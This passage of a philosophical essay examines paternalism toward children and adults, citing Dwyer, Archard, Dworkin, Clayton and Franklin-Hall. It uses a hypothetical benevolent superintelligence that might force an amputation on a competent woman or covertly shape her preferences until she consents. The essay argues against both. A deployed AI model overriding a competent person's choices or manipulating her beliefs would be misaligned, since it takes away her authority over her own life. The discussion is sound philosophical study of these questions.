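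Godwin suspects that people often reach different conclusions about children and adults by counting similar interests unequally. If an adult would find something humiliating, we treat that as a strong reason not to do it to her, especially if it is meant for her own good. When a teenager is embarrassed, adults may find it funny or take it as more evidence that she is immature. People may also give extra weight to children's welfare. Godwin mentions that the media report children's deaths separately from adults', and that a small risk to a child can cause more alarm than a larger risk to an adult. Both habits make it easier to justify overriding a child, but they conflict with the principle that equal interests should count equally.

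Children have more to lose than adults because they have more years ahead of them, and it is fair to count that difference. Suppose everyone who survives the infection lives to 82, and a year with a prosthesis is worth nine-tenths of a year with both feet. Before we subtract the harm of using force, amputation gains the 12-year-old the equivalent of 27.4 years and the 42-year-old 15.6. But the gain is almost the same at 17 (25.4 years) as at 18 (25.0). As Godwin says, if remaining years explained our concern, it would decline steadily with age, but it drops sharply once a person becomes an adult.

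Her objection counts against any general discount on children's interests, but it doesn't show that children's and adults' interests are always equally strong. A three-year-old who is carried to bed screaming may have forgotten about it by morning, while an adult would have good reason to take precautions against it happening again. But a guardian has to find such differences in the people concerned, and the physician found none that could make the adult's interest in choosing twenty times as important as the child's.

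### Whose interests the guardian may count

So far the balance has included only the patient's own interests. Parents, hospitals and governments have interests too, and a guardian might be tempted to count them. *Clarifying Parens Patriae* (Dwyer, 2025) discusses this in relation to the state. *Parens patriae* ("parent of the country") is the state's legal power to protect people who can't protect themselves. Courts use it for children and for adults with conditions such as advanced dementia.

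Dwyer contrasts *parens patriae* with the state's ordinary power to govern, under which officials weigh everyone's interests and look for the best overall result. Some judges seem to treat *parens patriae* as an ordinary use of that power, with a reminder to pay special attention to the vulnerable person. On that approach, a court deciding where a disabled adult should live could consider a would-be guardian's disappointment at not getting the role.

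Dwyer thinks the state should instead act as a fiduciary, someone who must serve one person's interests exclusively, as a trustee does. He cites *Re Eve* (1986), in which a mother asked for permission to have her intellectually disabled daughter, Eve, sterilised. The Supreme Court of Canada refused. It sympathised with the mother, but held that the power to decide for Eve existed for Eve's benefit and that courts could not use it to relieve her carers.

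Dwyer's argument starts from how liberal states treat autonomous adults. An adult with diabetes can decide whether to take insulin, even if her family and the public would be better off if she took it. The decision is central to her life and doesn't threaten to harm anyone else. When the state makes the same decision for a diabetic child, it makes a choice that would be hers alone if she were autonomous. Since she has the same moral status as an adult, Dwyer presumes that only her interests should settle it. Officials may still decide how much public money to spend on medicine for everyone, but once a treatment is available to her, they must choose whatever is best for her.

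Some people think parents should have a say in their own right, not only as protectors of the child. Dwyer replies that nobody has yet found a general principle that gives one person a right to control another's life in this way. Even if someone did, such a right would serve the parents' interests, so it would not help explain why parents may override a child for her own good.

### Utilitarianism within one life

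Robert Nozick's phrase "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people" describes the view that only results matter in how we treat animals, while people have rights that good results can't override. Godwin suggests that we may think about children and adults in a similar way. When people argue about a parenting practice, someone often says that her own parents did it and she turned out fine, as if the result settled the matter. We don't usually defend how we treat adults by pointing to how they will turn out in thirty years.

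The phrase is only half right as a description of how we treat children. We apply something like utilitarianism within each child's own life, but we also give her something like Kantian protection against other people's interests. A utilitarian adds up benefits across individuals, so in principle she could make one child suffer to benefit several others more. Vallentyne's right to bodily security forbids this, because nobody may operate on a child unless the surgery is suitably in that child's own interest. The court in *Re Eve* likewise refused to sacrifice the daughter's interests for her mother's. A guardian may make a child worse off today so that she will be better off later, but not for somebody else's sake.

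### Balancing with a better guardian

The benevolent superintelligence in the test case meets all of Dwyer's requirements for a fiduciary. Pure balancing also favours it much more than any human guardian, because the superintelligence makes fewer mistakes.

Suppose that interfering with an adult benefits her by 40 when her guardian is right and harms her by 40 when the guardian is wrong, and that being forced harms her by another 5 in either case. A human guardian who is right 60% of the time produces an average net benefit of 24 − 16 − 5 = 3. A superintelligence that is right 99% of the time produces 39.6 − 0.4 − 5 = 34.2. If her interest in choosing is worth 10, it outweighs the benefit of the human guardian's interference but not the superintelligence's, even though nothing about her has changed.

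A superintelligence could also guarantee that the woman survives and give her a prosthesis as good as her own foot, which would raise the net benefit of forced amputation from 34.1 to 45. It might reduce the harm of force too. Godwin thinks the main harm in paternalism may be the anguish and humiliation of having someone override one's will, and a superintelligence could arrange the woman's circumstances so skilfully that she never noticed and felt neither. But losing control of one's life must be bad in some way even if one never finds out, because otherwise paternalism would be easiest to justify when it was best hidden, which is hard to believe.

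The formula does help her in one way, because it counts only the benefits she wouldn't obtain if left free. A superintelligence would be an excellent adviser, and if a clear explanation persuades her to have the operation, forcing her would add no benefit. But the formula would still permit force against anyone who heard the best possible case for amputation and refused, even though that refusal would be about as well considered as a human decision can be.

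The distinction between compensatory and non-compensatory paternalism might limit the superintelligence further. Compensatory paternalism makes up for an ability that a person lacks, as when a father holds a toddler's hand beside a road because she can't judge the traffic. Non-compensatory paternalism benefits someone without making up for a lack of ability, as when parents overrule a capable teenager's choice of university because another would suit her slightly better. This is harder to justify, even towards children, because the person could have made the decision herself.

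By ordinary standards the 42-year-old has every ability her decision requires, so forcing her would be non-compensatory. It would be compensatory only if having less of an ability than the superintelligence counted as lacking it. That is the comparative standard of competence, which permits far too much. The distinction between compensatory and non-compensatory paternalism is useful because it limits what a guardian may do even when the benefit is large. However, it also helps the 12-year-old, since the physician has tested her understanding and found nothing missing.

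### What could outweigh or block the benefit

Someone who wants to protect the adult while still balancing interests can give more weight to choosing. Brighouse explains that choosing contributes to well-being because a marriage or a career usually enriches a person's life only if she identifies with it, and she is more likely to do so if she helped to choose it. Someone assigned an ideal husband might never feel that the marriage was hers. A guardian who judged her interests accurately would therefore nearly always leave such decisions to her. This argument gives less support to leaving medical decisions to her, because antibiotics and amputation work equally well whether or not the patient identifies with them. And as long as the weight given to choosing is finite, a large enough benefit will outweigh it. She would have a great deal of freedom, but only where the superintelligence calculated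 that freedom was best for her.

The value of learning might also be a reason not to interfere with the 42-year-old's choices. Dwyer attributes to Mill the view that people become more capable by making poor choices, and that others learn from watching them. But children have more to learn than adults and longer to use it, so learning would be an even stronger reason not to interfere with the 12-year-old's choices. Neither would learn anything from a choice that killed her. A superintelligence could also allow the instructive mistakes and prevent the rest, much as parents let a child fall off a low wall but keep her away from a high one.

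A right that nobody weighs against benefits would block the result completely. Schapiro has developed a Kantian case for such a right, which Brighouse finds compelling. This case bases the right on a person's mature capacity to demand reasons from herself and others, not on how well she chooses. In every row of the table, the physician would then need her consent to amputate her foot, and the superintelligence's better forecasts would make no difference.

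Dwyer gives two explanations of why states leave adults alone. The utilitarian one is that people's lives generally go best when they run them themselves, and the other is based on respect for their dignity. The superintelligence, as a better judge, undermines only the utilitarian explanation, just as a better judge defeats only one of the two arguments Dworkin finds in Mill.

But Dwyer insists that children have dignity too, and so do adults with dementia. Dignity therefore can't explain why the 42-year-old's right protects her choices while the 12-year-old's protects only her interests. Vallentyne and Brennan attribute the difference to autonomy, and Brighouse's Kantian attributes it to a mature capacity to give and demand reasons. Defenders of interest protection then face the same threshold problem as the accounts based on competence and a settled will, because the 12-year-old may already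 meet any standard of autonomy that nearly every adult meets.

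## The caretaker thesis and the adult the child will become

Defenders of interest protection have to explain when a person's choices start to matter in their own right. Under the caretaker thesis, choice is central from the beginning, but a guardian chooses for the child, either as the child would choose if she were competent or in a way she will approve of as an adult. Archard, in *Children*, contrasts this view with child liberation, which would let children decide for themselves.

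Caretakers can value self-determination as highly as liberationists do. They think it belongs to the adult the child will become, and that someone has to manage that adult's affairs until the child grows up. Norvin Richards, whose view Grill reports, helps explain why the child can't do this herself. Richards grants that children have a will that deserves some respect, but thinks many of them don't yet see themselves as people who continue over time and make themselves who they are through their choices.

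### Hypothetical choice and later approval

The standards of hypothetical choice and later approval can give different answers. Suppose a nine-year-old wants to stop her swimming lessons because she hates cold water. A competent person who hated it as much as she does might well stop, so hypothetical choice supports letting her stop. But at thirty she may be glad that her father made her carry on, in which case later approval supports his decision.

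According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Rawls's version of hypothetical choice has guardians choose what they have reason to think the people in their care would choose if they had reached "the age of reason" and were deciding rationally. H. L. A. Hart used a similar idea to defend the choice theory of rights, which seems to leave children without rights. He let representatives exercise children's rights for them, choosing as the children would if they could. This raises questions about who should appoint the representatives, who could hold them to their task, and whether anyone can know what the child would have chosen.

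Dworkin describes parental paternalism as a wager that the child will come to see the wisdom of the restrictions, and he calls this later approval "future-oriented consent". Later approval limits how parents may use their authority, though it is not the source of that authority. A father who expects his son never to see the point of a restriction therefore has a reason not to impose it.

Later approval would be too strict a condition for every act of paternalism. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* discusses interference with people whose decisions are substantially impaired, roughly what Feinberg called soft paternalism. Such people will probably be grateful later, but the justification for interfering doesn't depend on their gratitude. The stranger who pulls back the man at Mill's bridge does nothing wrong, even if the man later condemns him.

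Some children will never become adults who could approve of their parents' decisions. The parents of a girl with a terminal illness still make her take medicine that relieves her pain and keep her away from the road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a child has an interest in avoiding harm even if she never lives beyond childhood. Her parents' authority must therefore rest at least partly on something other than her later approval.

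### Which adult the guardian should imagine

Hypothetical choice seems to avoid these problems, because nobody has to wait for the adult to appear. But the guardian has to know whom to imagine making the choice. Archard, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on children's rights, considers three candidates and thinks none of them is suitable.

- **Any rational adult.** The guardian asks what an adult would do in the child's situation. This works when a child is about to put her hand in a fire, because no rational adult would do that. It doesn't work when she has to choose between football and music, because rational adults differ.
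- **A grown-up version of this child.** The guardian imagines her as she is now, without her childish beliefs and desires. But much of what makes her this particular child may disappear with them, and nothing determines what should replace them.
- **The adult she will actually become.** This is a definite person, but which person it is depends partly on what the guardian decides.

The two patients with infected feet show how serious the difficulty is. The physician wants to know what the 12-year-old would choose if she were a competent adult. He has also examined a competent adult with the same infection, odds and reasons, and she refuses the amputation. Many other adults would accept it, but if the physician imagines the girl as one of them, he is treating his own opinion as her choice.

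Archard finds hypothetical choice much clearer for adults whose reason fails temporarily. We know what a man would have done if he had known that the bridge was unsafe, or if a drug had not persuaded him that he could fly. According to a later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mature adult has the capacity for autonomous choice even when a disturbed mind keeps her from using it. Her friends can ask what she would decide, given her own values, if her mind were not disturbed. A young child has no earlier competent self to consult, so her doctors have to consider her interests instead.

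A more intelligent guardian would face the same difficulty. A superintelligence could predict far better than any parent which adult each possible upbringing would produce. But different upbringings would produce different adults, and the superintelligence would still have to decide which of them to act for.

### An upbringing that produces its own approval

Archard (1993), in *Self-justifying paternalism*, discusses the circularity in justifying a guardian's interference with a child by the approval she gives as an adult. The interference may have shaped the values by which she later judges it. If so, her approval is an effect of the interference, and it is hard to see how that approval could also justify the interference.

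Archard's encyclopedia entry gives the example of parents who can let their son play football with his friends or make him go to his violin lesson. Depending on which they choose, he may become a well-paid sportsman who is glad that music didn't get in the way, or a soloist who is glad that his parents insisted.

A third possibility is that the parents raise him in a closed sect that teaches children to despise every other way of life. Suppose each adult he might become rates all three upbringings out of 100.

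| Upbringing | Footballer's rating | Violinist's rating | Sect member's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football with his friends | 85 | 50 | 10 |
| Daily violin practice | 40 | 90 | 10 |
| The closed sect | 5 | 5 | 100 |

Whichever upbringing the parents choose, they will win Dworkin's wager. If they try to maximize their son's approval, they will choose the sect, because it is best at teaching people to approve of it. The ratings also don't show that the parents should force him to do anything, since the footballer, whose parents let him do what he wanted, is nearly as pleased with his upbringing as the violinist.

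### Attempts to break the circle

One remedy is to ignore any approval that the upbringing itself caused. Applied strictly, this leaves almost nothing to count, because upbringing influences nearly everything a person values. A guardian might instead ignore each adult's rating of his own upbringing and average the ratings that the others give it. Football then scores 30, the violin 25 and the sect 5. The sect comes last, as it should, but the order of the other two depends on which adults the guardian thought to include. Suppose the boy could also have become a pianist, who rates violin practice at 80, football at 20 and the sect at 5. The violin's average rises to 43 and football's falls to 27, putting the violin first.

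It seems better to ask how the approval came about. If a violinist knows what he missed and feels free to criticise his parents, his approval is some evidence that they did well. A sect member's approval is much weaker evidence if he has heard only lies about the outside world. This test rules out the sect's indoctrination without ruling out education. But the footballer may be as well informed as the violinist. Both upbringings then pass the test, and the parents still need a reason to force the violin on a boy who wants to play football.

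Another remedy is to rely only on aims common to every life. Dworkin suggests that anyone would want certain goods, such as health, in order to pursue his own good, whatever he takes that to be. He notes that people defend compulsory schooling this way too. A boy will want to be healthy whether he becomes a footballer or a violinist, so a parent who has him vaccinated isn't relying on values that she will later instil in him. This approach justifies a good deal of ordinary parenting and leaves the choice between football and music open, which seems right.

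Dworkin recognizes, however, that someone may rank even life below another value, as a Christian Scientist does who would rather die than accept a blood transfusion. Both patients with infected feet want to live, and both would rather risk death than lose a foot. If survival is useful in any life, it is as useful in the woman's as in the girl's. The imagined approval is also no longer needed, because the physician could say that he is protecting the girl's interests. Archard similarly thinks we must choose what is best for a child rather than what an imagined adult version of her would choose.

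A guardian might also limit herself to keeping the child's options open, as defenders of a right to an open future recommend. This is not completely neutral between the adults the child could become. A child who has learned to compare many ways of living will probably grow up glad to be able to choose among them, but a child from a traditional religious community may be just as glad to have grown up with firm beliefs. In both cases, the upbringing again shapes the adult's approval of it. To justify preferring openness, the guardian needs a separate argument that it is better to be able to choose one's way of life.

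### What the later adult could reject

Clayton (2013), in *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing*, appeals to rejection instead of approval. We don't choose the state we are born into, and it forces us to do things, so he thinks it should act only on principles that citizens can endorse whatever their religion or way of life. Children don't choose their families either, and parents also force them to do things. He therefore thinks a similar limit applies to parents.

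An obvious objection is that a small child has no reasoned convictions for her parents to violate. Clayton replies that she will have them later, and may then look back and reject what her parents did. His argument has three premises:

1. Retrospective rejection is morally troubling, and parents have weighty reasons to avoid it.
2. Parents know that if they enrol their child in a religious practice, she might later reject having been enrolled.
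3. There are adequate ways to raise her without enrolling her.

He concludes that parents have a weighty reason not to enrol her. The conclusion also applies to committed atheists who encourage a young child to reject religion, and to parents who promote a controversial ideal of sexuality or worthwhile work. In *Independence for Children*, Clayton describes the aim as an upbringing from which people are not alienated later in life.

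Few parents meet this standard. Hohl (2025) notes in *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children* that such views depart from the common-sense view that parents may deliberately influence what their children come to value. Clayton expects critics to complain that the upbringing he recommends would be insipid, or that it would stop parents from protecting children against harmful activities and false beliefs.

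His test handles the circularity better than later approval does. The sect can't defend itself by pointing to its contented members, because the parents had to consider every adult the child might have become, including those who would have hated the sect. But the test restricts what parents may do with their authority without explaining why they have any. It also assumes that the child will be educated well enough to reject her parents' values if she disagrees with them, and thorough indoctrination would prevent that as effectively as it would produce approval.

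### Applying the standards to a competent adult

The 42-year-old is already the kind of competent adult on whose behalf a caretaker makes choices for a child. If the superintelligence asks what she would choose if she were competent, the answer is the antibiotics she actually chooses. Hypothetical choice supports the amputation only if "competent" means something much more demanding, such as knowing every relevant fact and weighing each one correctly. The superintelligence would then be replacing her actual choice with that of an imagined woman who is better at choosing.

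Dworkin comes close to allowing this. He describes a driver who knows the risks of not wearing a seat belt but thinks the inconvenience of fastening it outweighs them. Dworkin is inclined to call this weighing irrational. He argues that after a serious accident the driver would admit the inconvenience wasn't so bad, so in a sense he would not want to go on as he does. The superintelligence could make the same argument about the woman's foot.

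But Dworkin limits the argument by asking what fully rational people would accept as a kind of insurance against their own failings. He thinks they would want protection against decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, including risking death from an infection. Yet he sees no reason for them to accept an absolute prohibition, even on suicide. He thinks they might agree to a waiting period, or to a mandatory meeting with a board whose approval the person wouldn't need. On that model, the superintelligence could insist that the woman hear the case for amputation, and it could wait for her answer as long as the infection allowed.

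Dworkin also expects rational people to limit such powers because lawmakers can be ignorant, malicious or stupid. The superintelligence has none of these faults, so some people might want to give it much broader powers. Others would not, and a person who has never agreed to such powers is not bound by them. Dworkin contrasts hypothetical agreement with the case of Odysseus, who ordered his men to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas when he heard the Sirens. If the woman had told the superintelligence last year to disregard any refusal of life-saving surgery, it could appeal to her own instruction, but she has given no such instruction.

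Franklin-Hall observes that even when an adult is behaving irrationally, we usually think we may interfere only if she would welcome it in a clear-headed moment. The woman is clear-headed now, and she doesn't welcome it. He also holds that an adult is normally the final judge of her own interests, even when someone else is a better judge of them. He allows for a possible exception where the result would be catastrophic. A 50% risk of death might qualify, but the exception would then apply to human doctors as well, and most people don't think human doctors may operate on her against her will.

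Later approval doesn't justify paternalism toward the woman either. If she lives, she will have older selves, but they have no more authority than she has now, and we already let adults make choices that limit their later freedom.

Counting approvals is also odd when one possible outcome is death. Suppose that anyone who survives the infection is glad of the treatment she had. Amputation then gives the woman a 99% chance of having an older self who approves, and antibiotics give her a 50% chance. These chances differ only because the dead don't approve of anything, so a guardian who counts approvals is only counting survivors. The woman has already considered her chance of surviving and decided to take the risk.

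### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, applied a form of hypothetical choice to adults. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that people should build the first superintelligence to act on what human beings would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and "had grown up farther together", to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

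The phrase about growing up brings the proposal close to the caretaker thesis, since it implies that today's adults still have some growing up to do. However, the extrapolation starts from values that they already hold, so the superintelligence has much more to base its judgment on than the parents of a small child do. Yudkowsky was also thinking about how an AI should act for humanity as a whole, not about one patient's treatment. Perhaps nearly everyone, on reflection, would want adults to make the final decisions about their own bodies, in which case an AI that followed his proposal would leave the woman alone.

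Suppose a guardian applied the idea to her individually. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how far an extrapolated wish is from anything the person could accept at present. She would readily agree to a nearby wish once somebody explained it to her, but she would find a very distant one incomprehensible. If her extrapolated wish for the amputation is nearby, the superintelligence can explain it and get her consent, so it does not need to override her. If the wish is very distant, the woman who would want the operation is so unlike the patient that it is hard to see why her wish should count as the patient's own.

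Between these extremes are wishes that she would come to share only after a long education. She might die of the infection before finishing it, which seems the best case for operating first and explaining afterwards. Her case resembles that of the man at the bridge, but he would change his mind after hearing one sentence, while she would have to become a somewhat different person.

She could also grow up in more than one way. She might first spend a year among people who live happily with a prosthesis, or first among people who took a serious risk to keep a limb and never regretted it. If the order of these experiences affected what she finally wanted, there would be two extrapolated women with different wishes. The guardian would then face the same problem as the parents choosing between football and the violin.

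### Predicting what a patient would choose

When an adult is unconscious and has left no instructions, doctors have to rely on hypothetical choice, and they often ask her relatives what she would have wanted. David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, reviewed studies that compared patients' treatment preferences with their surrogates' predictions, and found that the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Brian Earp and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed that a language model trained on material about the patient, such as her own writing, might help predict what she would choose.

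If such a system proved more accurate than relatives, doctors would have good reason to consult it about an unconscious patient. Better evidence of her values would make them more likely to treat her as she would have wished. For a young child, the system would have no mature values to work from. It could learn what the child tends to ask for, but her parents already know that.

A competent adult can say for herself whether she accepts a treatment. Suppose a system correctly predicts the decisions of 95 patients in 100, and predicts that a 42-year-old woman will accept an amputation. If she refuses, the obvious conclusion is that she is one of the five it gets wrong. The 95% figure can't support a claim that the system has found what she would want under better conditions, because it came from comparing predictions with what actual patients decided, and nobody can ask her what she would decide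 under those conditions.

Even a perfect prediction that someone would consent is not consent. A man who can always predict how his wife will vote is not entitled to fill in her ballot. Likewise, a surgeon may not operate until the patient gives her consent, even if he can predict that she will.

Sometimes there may be nothing definite to predict, because an adult's preferences can depend on how somebody presents the options. Suppose a patient would accept an operation if her doctor gave the chance of survival, but refuse it if he gave the chance of death. A system could predict both answers perfectly without settling which one to act on, and whoever chose the description would be making part of her decision.

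### A guardian who can shape preferences

"Wager" is a good word for what parents do, because they may fail to pass on their values, which teenage children often reject. Since children can reject what they are taught, a grown child's approval of her upbringing can be informative.

Suppose parents impose 100 restrictions, 50 wise and 50 unwise. Their grown children approve of 80% of the wise ones and 30% of the unwise ones, or 40 and 15 restrictions respectively. A restriction they approve of therefore has a 73% chance of having been wise. Now suppose a guardian can shape a child's values so well that she will approve of 99% of restrictions of either kind. A restriction she approves of then has only a 50% chance of having been wise, the same as any other restriction, so her approval is no evidence that it was wise.

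In the test case we stipulated that the superintelligence judges well, so it doesn't need the woman's approval as evidence. But later approval was also supposed to give a person some authority over what happened to her, by letting her accept or reject it from her own point of view. If the superintelligence has arranged for her to be pleased, she has no chance to reject what happened, so her approval gives her little, if any, of that authority.

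Clayton's argument would also need revision. His second premise, that the child might later reject her upbringing, depends on parents being unable to predict or control the convictions she will form. A guardian that could fix those convictions in advance could enrol her in any way of life with no risk that she would later object. Clayton could still argue that this violates her independence, but he would have to object to the control itself, whether or not she ever resented it.

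A superintelligence might not need to wait for later approval. It could arrange what the woman reads, whom she meets and how her options look so that she wants the amputation before the surgeon mentions it. She would then agree, and the surgeon would not have to override her. The interference would have happened in the months before, when she had no particular decision to refuse.

We could try to rule this out by counting her agreement only if she reached it through accurate information and free criticism, as we did with the violinist and the sect member. This would exclude lies, but a superintelligence could still lead her to the answer it wanted by choosing the order and emphasis of true statements. A stronger safeguard would be to ask her beforehand whether she was willing to have her preferences changed in this way, since her answer would at least come from values that the superintelligence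 had not yet shaped.

Nobody can ask a small child that question, and any upbringing will shape her values. If her parents don't shape them, her friends, her teachers and whatever she watches will. Some circularity is therefore unavoidable in bringing up a child, and the best her guardians can do is leave her able to criticise the result. With a competent adult, the superintelligence can avoid the circularity by asking her first and accepting her answer.

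## What depends on childhood being temporary

Parents lose their authority over a child at an age everybody knows in advance. The accounts discussed so far treat that age as a rough sign of something else, such as competence or a settled will. Franklin-Hall argues that age matters in its own right. Even if two people have the same psychological abilities, he thinks it can be right to treat one more paternalistically because she is at the beginning of her life and the other is in the middle of hers. His argument mainly concerns adolescents between about 14 and 18. For younger children, he finds the usual explanation, that they lack adult abilities, convincing enough.

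### Control over a choice and control over a life

Franklin-Hall distinguishes local autonomy, which is control over a particular choice now, from global autonomy, which is control over the shape of one's life. A man with a successful career and family may lead an autonomous life even though advertisers manipulate him daily and he spends much of his time feeding a caffeine addiction. A woman who chooses all her own meals, clothes and films has plenty of local autonomy, but she has very little global autonomy if her society lets her father pick her husband and forbid her to work.

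He calls global autonomy "life authorship". A person exercises it when she decides which family and working roles to take on, which long-term projects to pursue, which values to live by, and whether to live cautiously or recklessly. Everyone has a right to the opportunity for life authorship, but nobody is obliged to use it. The right requires an adequate range of possible lives rather than any particular one, and opportunities to develop basic human capabilities such as those for knowledge, close relationships, religion, raising children, productive work and leisure.

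The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Respecting a person's autonomy means recognising that she has as much authority over her own life as other people have over theirs.
2. Whether a restriction denies her that authority depends partly on its place in her life as a whole.
3. A limited period of restriction at the start of life can be a normal preparation for full authority, in which case it doesn't deny that she is entitled to it.
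4. So adults may hold an adolescent to a higher standard of competence than they apply to each other, provided that she can expect to benefit.

Franklin-Hall supports the claim about a restriction's place in a life with a comparison to marriage. Spouses who respect each other as equals may still act paternalistically occasionally, as when a husband hides his wife's cigarettes. Franklin-Hall thinks the spouses will probably see such acts as consistent with that respect because of the relationship the acts belong to. The comparison isn't exact, since the wife can also hide things from her husband or leave him, and a 16-year-old has no such power over her parents.

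### The conditions on restricting adolescents

Not everything that ends at 18 is acceptable on this view. Franklin-Hall sets several conditions:

- The restriction must sincerely aim at the adolescent's good, have a reasonable prospect of achieving it, and belong to a period that prepares her for full authority.
- It must be public knowledge that she will acquire that authority as a matter of course in a few years.
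- She must not yet have built a life out of adult roles, such as a marriage or a career, which the restriction would interrupt.
- The restriction must leave her an adequate range of lives as an adult.

Some decisions can't wait until 18. A tennis player may have to train full time at 15 or never reach the top, and a pregnant teenager has to decide within months. Franklin-Hall thinks it permissible to stop an adolescent from imprudently leaving school for a sporting career, because many other worthwhile lives remain open to her. He thinks it probably wrong to force a pregnant teenager to carry to term, because that may not leave her an adequate range of worthwhile lives. He also defends a separate right of conscience, which forcing her to have an abortion could violate. Acting against one's deepest convictions can seriously damage self-respect at any age, so a person gains this right as soon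 as she can hold convictions.

Franklin-Hall's protection for conscience could matter in medicine. In England and Wales, an adolescent who understands a treatment can consent to it herself, but if she refuses it, a parent or a court can consent in her place (Skelton, Forsberg and Black 2021, *Overriding Adolescent Refusals of Treatment*). In *Treating Adolescents Differently*, Skelton, Black and Forsberg give the example of Hilary, a 16-year-old with Crohn's disease who understands that he needs a blood transfusion to survive but refuses it because it conflicts with his values. They think a parent or a court might justifiably override him. If his values are religious, the protection for conscience seems to forbid this. But Franklin-Hall's concern for life authorship seems to permit it, because Hilary will have no adult life to direct if he dies.

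The 12-year-old with the infected foot is an easier case, although she is a little younger than the adolescents Franklin-Hall has in mind. She would rather keep her foot, but she has no moral or religious objection to amputation. With a prosthetic foot, she would still have an adequate range of careers and relationships, all of which she would lose if she died. The physician could therefore override her while admitting that she reasons as well as the 42-year-old, whose adult life is already under way. These two patients were difficult for the other accounts, which depended on finding a difference between their minds.

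### Authority that runs for a period

Franklin-Hall looked beyond competence because of the Dilemma of Liberal Education, the conflict between leaving minimally competent people alone and educating them far beyond that minimum. He adds that an adolescent probably needs an adult's basic abilities before she can learn some things, such as how to examine the beliefs she grew up with. He also says that she may not see the value of a subject until she has half learned it.

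He resolves the dilemma by limiting educational authority to a period of time instead of making it last until a child reaches some level of development. During that period, adults may prepare her for life as well as they can. Afterwards, she is independent as long as she has the minimal competence that almost all adults have. Her teachers may therefore keep her at school after she becomes competent, but they can't keep her there until she is wise.

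Franklin-Hall's view makes sense of a parent who treats her 16-year-old more paternalistically than her 22-year-old, while admitting that the 16-year-old is more mature. If competence were what mattered, she would have to reverse her treatment of them or find some fault in the younger one. On this view, she can say that the older one is now living his own life while the younger one is still preparing for hers.

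Franklin-Hall wouldn't let the parent restrict the 16-year-old in matters where the girl would do best deciding for herself, even if only because she would learn from her mistakes. A mature adolescent will therefore still have a good deal of freedom. The parent may treat the two siblings differently mainly when each is about to make a moderately foolish decision. She may stop the 16-year-old from dropping out of school, but she can only try to persuade the 22-year-old not to drop out of university.

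### Short lives, old age and Methuselah

Paternalism is harder to justify by the promise of later authority when an adolescent will die young. Suppose a minimally competent 15-year-old has an incurable illness and is likely to die at 17. Franklin-Hall thinks we should treat her as an adult sooner than others her age, because she is no longer at the beginning of her life. This seems right, and competence alone wouldn't explain it, since the illness hasn't improved her judgement. The 12-year-old with the infected foot can't use the same argument, because she has a 99% chance of surviving if the surgeon operates.

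The case for limiting people's freedom before their adult lives begin doesn't easily extend to limiting it after their main work is done. Unlike the restrictions of youth, a loss of freedom in old age doesn't prepare anyone to direct her own life, so it is harder to see as part of an autonomous life. Franklin-Hall concedes that paternalism in old age does less to undermine life authorship when someone's remaining projects matter less to who she is. But some careers peak when other people are retiring, and some retired people finally have time for what they care about most. He also borrows Ronald Dworkin's comparison of the end of life to the last scene of a play, in which everything has a special intensity.

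A much longer life might justify a longer apprenticeship. Franklin-Hall says that for "a race of Methuselahs" it might well last one or two hundred years. But he doesn't assume that extending it in proportion to their lifespan would be good for them. They would still need time to choose their projects and decide in what order to pursue them, and to start families while they were fertile. The longer the apprenticeship went on after puberty, the harder it would be to stop them from taking on adult responsibilities.

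In Genesis, Methuselah lives for 969 years. The table compares an ordinary life with a life of that length, assuming that people become minimally competent at 15 in both.

| | Ordinary life | Methuselah's life |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life | 82 years | 969 years |
| Age of majority | 18 | 200 |
| Share of life before majority | 22% | 21% |
| Competent years before majority | 3 | 185 |
| Those years as a share of life | 4% | 19% |

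The apprenticeship takes up about the same share of Methuselah's life as of an ordinary person's. But he spends nearly a fifth of his life competent and still under somebody else's authority, compared with about a twenty-fifth of an ordinary person's. Anyone who thinks overruling a competent person matters at all should find his situation much worse.

### Whether a later gain cancels a present wrong

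A competent adolescent might object that adults wrong her now by restricting her, even if she will be free later. Krepski (2025), in *Why Well-Being as an Educational Aim Constrains Paternalism in Schools*, argues that children's capacities for autonomy are as broad and important as those of adults, and that students can't have well-being without autonomy. If so, the prospect of freedom at 18 doesn't make up for the well-being a student loses when she is denied autonomy at 16.

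We can test the complaint by imagining a country that puts every citizen under guardianship from age 40 to 43. Everyone goes through it, everyone knows when it ends, and it lasts as long as the period from 15 to 18. It might prepare people for a better old age. Most of us would still object, and so would Franklin-Hall, because it would interrupt lives that people have already started to build. So a restriction isn't justified just because it is temporary. His argument depends just as much on the claim that an adolescent doesn't yet have an adult life to interrupt.

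A 16-year-old may already run a band, belong to a church that her parents dislike and have been in love for a year. Franklin-Hall argues that adolescents generally don't find restrictions demeaning, so long as adults apply them sincerely and judiciously. Even small children, however, sometimes resent being treated like children. Franklin-Hall's claim may be true of a rule about homework, but it seems less true of a rule that ends a friendship.

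He also points out that restriction can give young people a kind of freedom that adults rarely have, because it spares them some decisions with long-term consequences. Skelton and colleagues make a similar benefit, which they call "shielding", central to their own account. Shielding is protection from the full effect of one's decisions, and they think it is good in itself for adolescents. In their earlier article, they reject the argument from stage of life and justify treating adolescents differently from adults on the basis of what makes an adolescent's life go well.

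Shielding is a more direct answer to the complaint than life authorship, because the adolescent benefits now. But adults might like a safety net too, and a superintelligence could provide an excellent one. Skelton and colleagues therefore need to hold that different things are good for people at different stages of life. They insist that we may not treat vulnerable adults as we treat adolescents if those adults can decide for themselves, even when a bad decision would be disastrous. If they are right, the 42-year-old may ask for protection from her own mistakes, but the superintelligence can't impose it on the ground that it would be good for an adolescent.

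Neil Manson's defence of the English rule also relies on adolescence being a transition. He thinks that if we may restrict adolescents where the danger is unlikely to be fatal, we should not reject restrictions where serious harm is clear and imminent. Skelton and colleagues reply that we accept the first kind of restriction without the second for adults, who must wear seat belts but may refuse life-saving treatment.

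### Whether the stage is only a custom

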